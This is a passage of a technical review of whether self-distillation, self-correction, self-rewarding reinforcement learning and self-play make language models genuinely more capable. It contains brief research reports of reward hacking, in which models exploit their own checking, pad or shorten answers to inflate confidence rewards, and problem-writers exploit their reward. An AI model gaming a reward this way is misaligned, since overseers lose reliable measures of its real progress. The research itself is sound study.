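If the student's gain comes from the context in the teacher's prompt, removing that context should remove the gain. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with OPSD in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*. The original recipe also turns on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, for the teacher but not for the student. They therefore varied the context and the thinking mode separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, in percent, with thinking off at test time.

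| What the teacher saw | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| A solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The starting model scored 19.3% with thinking off and 63.1% with it on. The student did best when the teacher had no reference solution. What training taught the student was the habit of thinking, and many of its answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. Thinking already raised the starting model's score before this training, so this is clearly elicitation, though only partial.

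With thinking on at test time, the best versions of OPSD gained only 0.8 to 2.2 points on the models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and 7.4 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Such gains are easy to confuse with the effect of sampling settings. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 improved Qwen3-1.7B's score on four sets of competition problems from 34.0% to 38.1% without further training.

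*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) also found that a variant it calls repulsive self-distillation did no better than turning on the model's thinking mode. But a contrastive variant also improved a model with no thinking mode, so mode switching doesn't explain every gain.

SDPO has a different weakness, which is that it can teach a model to solve the training problems without making it better at new ones. Its published programming results came from training on all the LiveCodeBench problems with half of each problem's tests hidden, then testing on the same problems. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced the gains and then held out half of the problems. On Qwen3-8B, SDPO raised accuracy on the training problems by 23.1 points measured by the tests used in training and 18.4 points measured by the hidden tests. On new problems, SDPO lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it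 by 3.7. In science, training on one subject lowered average accuracy across the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points.

Adhinarta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the updates themselves. An ideal teacher would follow the reweighting formula for rewards, and imitating it would move the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning. They compared the first updates GRPO and SDPO made to Qwen3-8B with the direction that raises reward on unseen programming problems. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and negative for opposed ones, was 0.121 for GRPO and −0.167 for SDPO. Seeing a right answer evidently doesn't make the teacher a good judge of the student's attempts.

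In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, SDFT improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an average of 2.2 points, and OPSD improved it by 0.3. Most of SDFT's gain came from tool use, where accuracy rose from 61.8% to 73.5%. A demonstration of a tool call shows the exact form the call should take, so much of that rise may come from formatting calls correctly.

### Documents and critiques

*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) used documents as the context and had no answer key. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote one question about each of several hundred mathematical documents. Qwen3-4B-Base then answered each question eight times with the document in view. If at least four answers agreed, the model trained, without the document, on the reasoning that led to the agreed answer. *GATES* discarded any reasoning that mentioned the document. Here the teacher writes full solutions and the student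 learns to copy them.

Accuracy without documents rose from 46.0% to 62.0% on 50 held-out questions, or eight more correct answers. Without the agreement filter, it rose to 54.0%. Each held-out question came from its own document, so the model could not have learned that document's contents in training. It must have learned something more general or become more reliable. Results on four public mathematics benchmarks suggest that it became more reliable. The average accuracy of the majority answer among eight attempts rose from 20.2% to 35.4%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight rose only from 54.3% to 61.3%. Stein and colleagues also conclude that much of the improvement made existing abilities more dependable.

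Kara and Ersoy kept the method fixed and changed the form of the context. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B. A 32-billion-parameter critic read each of the student's attempts alongside a reference solution, copied the correct steps word for word, and rewrote the faulty ones. The table shows the results on 30 test problems, with 12 answers per problem.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 12 (%) |
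|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward (GRPO) | 19.72 | 76.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 86.67 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 90.00 |

The critique beat the pass/fail reward by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. In the sample answers Kara and Ersoy examined, a reference solution lowered the teacher's probability for almost every token, even in a correct answer, because the solution used a different approach or different wording. The critique followed the student's approach, so the teacher lowered probabilities mainly where the student had made a mistake.

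The critique added less than the 16.11 points suggest. Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint for each measure on the same 30 problems, and by the end of training the gap between self-distillation and GRPO was about 8 points. They also used a thinking teacher and a non-thinking student, the pairing that produced OPSD's gains even with no solution in the prompt. Comparing the critique with the reference solution is fairer because both used that pairing, but a difference of 5.27 points on 30 problems is small. Any knowledge the context added came from a reference solution and a model nearly 20 times the student's size, so saying that the student taught itself would be misleading.

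### What a stronger model's reasoning adds

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested the source of the teacher's context separately from its correctness. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on mathematics problems with pictures. The teacher saw a solution from either a 35-billion-parameter model or the student's starting version. Correct solutions from the larger model raised average accuracy by 3.69 points, and incorrect ones raised it by 2.98. Correct solutions from the student's starting version raised it by 1.02 points.

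A wrong solution helps almost as much as a right one because most of its steps are similar. Radevski and colleagues measured how the context changed the teacher's signal at each token of the student's answers. Wrong and right solutions changed the signal in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for two right solutions to the same problem. A solution to a different problem gave a signal about a quarter as strong, with a similarity of 0.34. The wrong solutions were probably close to correct, since the larger model had also solved each of these problems at least once.

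This result seems to conflict with the OPSD experiments, in which a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as the right one. The thinking mode probably explains the difference. When Radevski and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with a thinking mode on text-only mathematics, an unrelated solution still produced about half the signal. The model that read images had no thinking mode, so the content of the context mattered more.

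The pattern of gains also fits the smaller model having learned something from the larger one. Accuracy did not change on problems that both models had solved before training. On problems that only the larger model had solved, it rose by 11.8 points after training on correct solutions and by 11.1 after training on incorrect ones. But Radevski and colleagues sorted the problems by a single attempt from each model, and on further attempts the smaller model averaged 26.6% on this group before training. That average could mean that it solved each problem about a quarter of the time, in which case the larger model's reasoning made an existing ability more reliable. It could also mean that it always solved about a quarter of the problems and could not solve the rest, in which case the reasoning may have taught it a new ability. Giving the smaller model several hundred attempts at each of these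 problems before training would show which is true.

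## Judging self-critique and self-given rewards

A model can sometimes recognise a mistake that it failed to avoid. Developers can use this ability by asking the model to revise its answers, or by turning its judgement into a reward for training. Revision leaves the model unchanged, so if it uses no outside information, any gain is elicitation, provided the budget allows the extra prompts. Training on self-given rewards could do more, because practice on one problem can change the model's answers to others.

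### Asking a model to correct itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in context. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about a point on GSM8K, but from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. Many wrong options in CommonSenseQA look plausible, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them.

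A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained self-correction directly. Before training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. Their method, SCoRe, begins by training the second attempt while holding the first close to the starting model's. It then trains both, with a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

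$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns 1 + α, repeating a correct one earns 1, and spoiling a correct one costs α.

After SCoRe, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Training improved the second attempt mostly by teaching the model to leave correct answers alone. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In programming, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model did learn to fix more wrong answers, correcting 15.2% of problems instead of 7.9%. SCoRe needs no answer key at test time, but its training rewards came from an answer key, or from unit tests in programming, so the model did not learn self-correction from its own judgement.

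### Where newer models stand

Later models correct themselves well when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, where checking is much harder, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

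This pattern fits the generation-verification gap, and so does the failure of self-critique when the model lacks a needed fact. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a model wrote and answered questions to check its own answers, then revised them. Its error rate on formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, fell only from 31.3% to 29.5% because the model could not supply the reference value.

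Models also tend to overlook their own mistakes, possibly because whatever caused a mistake also leads the model to approve it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning but 44.1% of another model's.

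Agents that can run commands can use the results to check their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents nearly always checked their first complete solution. They noticed 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those they noticed, or about 30% of all wrong solutions. When their checks found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last, but outside information from the programs they ran contributed to that gain.

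### From self-judgement to reward

Researchers at Meta introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model writes several answers to a request and grades each one, and training then makes the higher-graded answers more likely. If the model grades an answer *m* times and writes the grades *g*₁ to *g*ₘ, the reward is their average:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j$$

This works for open-ended requests that have no answer key, but it carries any bias in the model's judgement into training.

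For problems with short final answers, a vote can replace the written grade. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each problem, treated the most common one as correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with it:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the most common answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 problems without their answers, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

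To see what such a reward does, take two problems that a model gets right 40% of the time. On the first, the wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer wins the vote. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 45% and wins. If *m* is the winner's probability, the reweighting formula from earlier gives its new probability as

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

Each update multiplies the winner's odds by *e*^(1/β), and all other answers shrink in proportion. The table uses β = 1.

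| Updates | First problem: right answer | Second problem: favourite wrong answer | Second problem: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 69% | 23% |
| 2 | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 94% | 4% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 0.6% |

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that repeated updates of this kind lead the model to give its initial majority answer every time. In the limit, the solutions that reach this answer keep the same relative proportions as in the starting model, so the process only sharpens the starting distribution. They extend the argument to confidence-based rewards.

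The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises that answer's probability. Those assumptions alone do not guarantee convergence to 100%, since a probability can keep rising and still level off at 80%. He and colleagues give the rate for ideal updates, as in the table, but each update in real training moves only part of the way.

The same answer may not win every vote. On the second problem, the right answer would win about a third of majority votes taken over 64 samples, and an early run of luck could put it permanently ahead. With 1,000 samples per vote, it would win only about 4% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors due to chance in sampling from errors due to a wrong majority. More samples make the vote steadier, but they can't correct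 a wrong majority, and there is generally no way to identify one without outside supervision.

Zuo and colleagues suggest why training can work even when many votes are wrong. Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because most wrong answers also differed from the vote's winner and correctly received no reward. However, rewards that are mostly correct can still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of answers to a problem are right, 17% share one mistake and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Then 73% of the rewards are correct, but all the positive reward goes to the shared mistake.

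### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from an answer key. At first, the votes worked as well as the key on three sets of competition problems. With further training on the votes, agreement with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts only delayed this collapse, to about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings.

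They also compared rewards based on confidence. In the table, *p*ₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position *t*, *y*ₜ is the token it wrote, and *T* is the length of the answer. *H* is entropy, which is high when the model is unsure, and *U* is the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

| Reward | Formula | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for agreeing with the vote, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
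| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Probability of the answer | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Low entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repetition |

The formulas explain these failures. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, as in the best-of-50 tests, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. When the reward is an average, the model can instead raise it by padding the answer with predictable text. He and colleagues conclude that all such methods eventually collapse. This goes slightly beyond their data, because self-certainty stayed stable at every number of rollouts they tried, though it brought little improvement.

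To observe sharpening directly, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its favoured answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but the model always collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems through local changes, while many problems force a change in its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from the starting model as the one trained on 32.

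Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more exact explanation. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others push the answers to every problem the same way, such as towards a particular number. In Ding's simplified model, each of *N* problems has two possible answers, and *zᵢ* measures how strongly the network prefers one of them on problem *i*. On average, training changes it at the rate

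$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, *F* is the push towards the answer that currently leads, ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared parameters. The first term pushes each problem towards its own leading answer and weakens as *N* grows, while the shared term does not weaken. With few problems, each one settles before a shared bias can build up, but with many, a small bias has time to grow until the network gives the same answer to every problem. Removing the shared direction from a small transformer prevented this collapse, as the theory predicts, but Ding did not test a large language model.

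### The collapse step as a forecast

He et al. use the collapse to test a starting model. They train the model on majority votes and record the collapse step, the first step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards agree with the answer key. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. Measuring it also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the full training on every model.

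They say the test needs no answer key. That is true of the training, but measuring the collapse step requires one, because they define that step by comparing the rewards with the true answers. The evidence also supports using the test to separate good candidates from bad ones more than to rank similar ones. With the fastest settings, three models collapsed by step 22, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps.

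If the result holds more widely, it suggests that an answer key helps most when the starting model's usual answers are already fairly reliable. This would fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities, but a model might also need that reliability to build new ones.

### The case for more than sharpening

When a model critiques its answers, it may use knowledge that it didn't use when writing them. The best evidence comes from Lee and Liang, who had Qwen3-4B write eight solutions to each question and check them itself. In one check, the model guessed the question from the solution and compared it with the real one. In the other two, it looked for factual and logical errors. A solution had to pass every check five times. Training the model on the solutions that passed raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics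 competition. When a single simple question about correctness replaced the three checks, the scores rose only to 64.7% and 43.7%.

Lee and Liang also ran the important control, in which the starting model generated and checked solutions in the same way during the test. It scored 68.0% and 45.3%. Training therefore let the model do in one call roughly what it could already do with up to 168. This is a large practical reduction in calls, but it counts as elicitation if the starting model is allowed 168 calls.

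Self-judgement can also resist collapse when answers are easy to check. He and colleagues rewarded models for Countdown solutions that the models themselves judged correct. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own checking, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Without knowing how often the starting model solved these puzzles when given many attempts, we can't tell whether the training elicited existing competence or created new competence.

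Another argument is that practice on one problem can improve answers to others, which a theory of single problems leaves out. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one benchmark, its scores on others rose too. In a study by He and colleagues, training on any one of six problems, with rewards that mostly favoured wrong answers, corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. But the same two had changed from wrong to right in the 25 single-problem runs, and the model's most confident answers to them were already usually right, so they are poor evidence of new competence. In another run, the model improved on competition problems after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. It can't have learned correct answers from those votes, so the gain more likely came from a general habit, as with random rewards.

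The most direct challenge to the sharpening theory is that trained models can beat the starting model's majority vote. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% by majority vote over 1,024 answers before training, and 68.1% with single answers after training on votes. They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition, so the label is probably a mistake. If training only reinforced the starting model's majority answers, it could not have raised accuracy this far. The majority answers may change as the model improves.

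He and colleagues' conclusion that the model can now solve a broader range of problems doesn't follow. In the worked example, the starting model's majority vote is wrong on the second problem, but the model has a 99.4% chance of finding the right answer at least once in ten attempts. Training that made this answer the most likely one would beat the vote without enabling the model to solve a problem it couldn't already solve in ten attempts. Determining whether training did more requires pass@k.

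The starting vote's accuracy may also have been unfairly low. On the easiest MATH500 problems, training on votes raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 25.9% to 71.2% and shortened its average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the earlier answers probably reached it before finishing. Learning to finish within the limit would improve the accuracy of both single answers and votes.

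### Checks before accepting a self-critique gain

A reader should first check whether the experiment used an answer key to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues stopped GPT-3.5 as soon as its answer was right, two rounds of correction raised its CommonSenseQA score from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have raised it nearly as much, to 87.9%, because two guesses among the four options left after a wrong answer succeed half the time.

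The comparison should also give both methods the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's solutions. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote reached 88.2%. SCoRe's corrections did improve on voting at an equal number of solutions. With 32 per problem, voting alone added 7.4 points, while using half of them for corrections added 10.5. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so it isn't clear how much of their gain a vote would have matched.

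Self-critique can look useful when it only supplies instructions that were missing from the first prompt. In a writing task with a list of required concepts, a published self-correction method had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt and got 81.8% without self-correction. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

For a trained model, it also matters how the researchers chose the final checkpoint. A self-given reward can't show when to stop training, because it keeps rising as accuracy collapses. If they picked the checkpoint that scored best on labelled problems, those labels were an outside input. Fixing the number of training steps in advance avoids that input.

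## Judging self-play and discovery with an outside checker

An exact checker removes the main weakness of self-given rewards, because it rejects wrong answers even when the model is confident in them. A steady supply of new problems also helps. On a fixed set, training soon runs out of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and the problems it still fails never earn a reward. If new problems that the model can sometimes solve keep appearing, each round of practice can make harder ones solvable. With both an exact checker and new problems, a loop could in principle go far beyond its starting model, as one did in board games.

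### How AlphaZero created competence

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that starts with random parameters. Given a position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

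Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has seldom tried. The share of the search spent on each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than *p*, because they reflect what happens several moves later. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends with result *z*, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

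$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the prediction of the game's result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it forces checkmate and devotes 70% of its effort to that move. Training then moves the network's probability from 2% towards 70%. In similar positions, the network gives the sacrifice a higher probability from the start, so the search can concentrate on the moves that come after it.

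AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. This counts as created competence even if the starting network is allowed to use search. That network's parameters are random, so its estimates are noise, and a search that relies on them gives reliable information only when it reaches the end of a game.

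The method depends on exact rules, which let the program simulate any move and score any finished game without error. It also needs games that can be generated quickly and in large numbers. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate them, and training drew on about 2.9 billion positions. The search must also choose better moves than the network it trains. If π were no better than *p*, the network would learn nothing by imitating it.

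### Language models that set their own problems

For a language model, a programming language or a proof assistant can take the place of the rules. The other conditions are harder to meet. Most loops for language models sample complete answers, with no equivalent of AlphaZero's search. The rules of chess also define what is worth learning, whereas a model that writes its own problems can write useless ones.

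In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model to propose and solve programming tasks. Each task has a program, an input and an output. The model proposes the program and an input, for example, and Python runs them to get the output. The model must then predict the output from the other two parts. Other tasks ask it to find a suitable input or to write the program. If the model solves a fraction *s* of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns

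$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This favours tasks that the model rarely solves but doesn't always fail. Average scores rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for a 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. The 7-billion model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on code. The "zero" in the name refers only to human-written training problems, since the models had already been pretrained and the researchers designed the task types.

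R-Zero, the majority-vote loop mentioned earlier, also dates from 2025. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes how R-Zero and several related loops choose and check their tasks. The method in the last row of the table comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

| Loop | What proposes the problems | What checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model that solves them | Python |
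| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | The solver's majority vote |
| Agent0 | A second copy, rewarded partly for problems that need tools | The majority vote of a solver with tools |
| SPICE | A model that reads documents | Reference answers drawn from the documents |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | A second copy, shown a theorem the solver can't prove | The proof assistant Lean |

R-Zero rewards the proposer for problems that make the solver uncertain, but a majority vote is least trustworthy on those problems. In the run described earlier, accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that loops collapse by default when they fail to control what enters the training data or to tie their rewards to something real.

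### Self-play against the starting model

An exact checker prevents false rewards, but it doesn't guarantee new competence. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coding models with their starting models on programming and competition mathematics. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem. The starting models scored slightly higher with many attempts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

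Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play can't extend a model's reasoning beyond the capacity it started with. Their formal argument covers answers that the starting model has zero probability of producing, so it has little bearing on answers that are merely very rare. The measurements do suggest that these runs mostly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find.

The same pattern appears in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026). Over three rounds of a self-training loop, Gemma 3 4B's single-attempt accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. The share of puzzles the model solved within 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

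Bailey and colleagues argue that earlier self-play levels off because the proposer learns to exploit its reward. A problem can be hard for the solver without helping it learn anything useful. Their method therefore starts from a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. For each one that the solver hasn't proved, a conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem. The solver tries both, and Lean checks every proof. A frozen copy of the model, called the guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer earns this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

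The solver began as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which developers had already trained heavily on Lean proofs. After 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 per theorem, the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning had left 1,346 theorems unproved. Self-Guided Self-Play proved about 130 of these, almost 10%, within 8 million attempts. It also outperformed repeated sampling without training. This is better evidence of new competence than the Absolute Zero results, although the self-play run had twice as many attempts. Settling the question would require giving the starting model the same number of attempts at those 130 theorems.

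The paper also reports that after 200 rounds and 1,600 attempts at each theorem, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had far more attempts, so the result doesn't mean that it had become the better prover.

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When the conjecturer wasn't given an unproved theorem, it still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the guide, more than 80% of the conjectures ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. When the researchers stopped training the conjecturer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write. An endless supply of problems therefore helps only if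 they keep leading towards something the solver can't yet do.

The method still seems to have a ceiling. A curve fitted to its progress levels off at 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the guide. The method also had outside help beyond Lean's verdicts. People supplied the original problems and refined the guide's instructions after reading its mistakes. GPT-5 mini removed theorems it classified as impossible to prove, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples to teach the guide its output format.

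### Training on one open problem

A loop can also train a model on the exact problem someone wants solved. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a problem whose solutions a program can score on a continuous scale, such as the running time of code. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, often by improving earlier ones, and then trains on the scores. A run costs about $500.

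Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where *R* is the reward and a larger β puts more weight on the best solutions. Suppose one solution in a group of 64 scores 1.0 and the others score 0.9. With β = 50, the best one gets about 148 times the weight of any other.

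The table compares the results with earlier records and with two methods that don't train the model. One keeps the best of 25,600 independent attempts. The other, OpenEvolve, makes the same number of attempts but builds on earlier solutions. The first three problems are to find a tighter bound on a mathematical constant, and the last is to write a faster program for a graphics chip.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
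|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |

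TTT-Discover set new records on three of the four problems. It missed the record on the second inequality, and it did not beat the best human entry in another programming contest.

On Erdős' problem, the untrained model also beat the earlier record, so a new record doesn't by itself prove that training added an ability. The evidence that it did is stronger for the graphics program, where the untrained model's best attempt was more than four times slower. But the untrained model's attempts were independent, so it also had no chance to build on earlier solutions, and we can't credit the whole difference to training. On the two inequalities, OpenEvolve, which involves no training, closed about 40% of the gap between independent attempts and TTT-Discover. It might have closed more if the length limit hadn't cut off many of its answers.

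*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model during the search. This model proposes high-level changes, and a larger model, whose weights stay fixed, writes the solutions. Any gain therefore comes from the small model learning which ideas to try, and the larger model implements them with programming skill it already had.

### What the proofs of 2026 establish

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Lean has checked a version of it. According to the conjecture, when a problem has many constraints to satisfy at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann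 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

These proofs rule out the simplest form of recall. Nobody had proved the Unique Games Conjecture before, so the training data could not have contained a proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said that the proof invents a completely new construction but also mentions a great deal of previous work. A model could have learned that earlier work in pretraining.

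Whether a self-improvement loop gave the model the ability to find the proof is a separate question. Pretraining may have supplied the skills, reinforcement learning may have added new ones, or a long search may have combined skills the starting model already had. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the model with the starting model, and OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

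Public information does limit how much search the model could have used. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to the company, most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of computing per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That rules out thousands of agents working together on a typical result, but a single run of that length can still try and abandon many approaches. One such run is therefore not comparable to one attempt in an ordinary pass@k test.

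A useful experiment would give the same problems to a model from before and after reinforcement learning, with both short and long token limits. If the earlier model succeeded with the longer limit, search over existing skills would explain the result. If it still failed at a limit where the later model succeeded, that would be evidence that training created new competence at that limit. Comparing models with different amounts of pretraining would help show what pretraining contributed.

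OpenAI's model solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it was given. Testing models on only those 372 would favour OpenAI's, so a random sample of 400 from the full list would be fairer. At Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, one long run on each sampled problem would cost $40,000 to $400,000 per model, if failures cost about as much as successes.

### Discovery as search and discovery as learning

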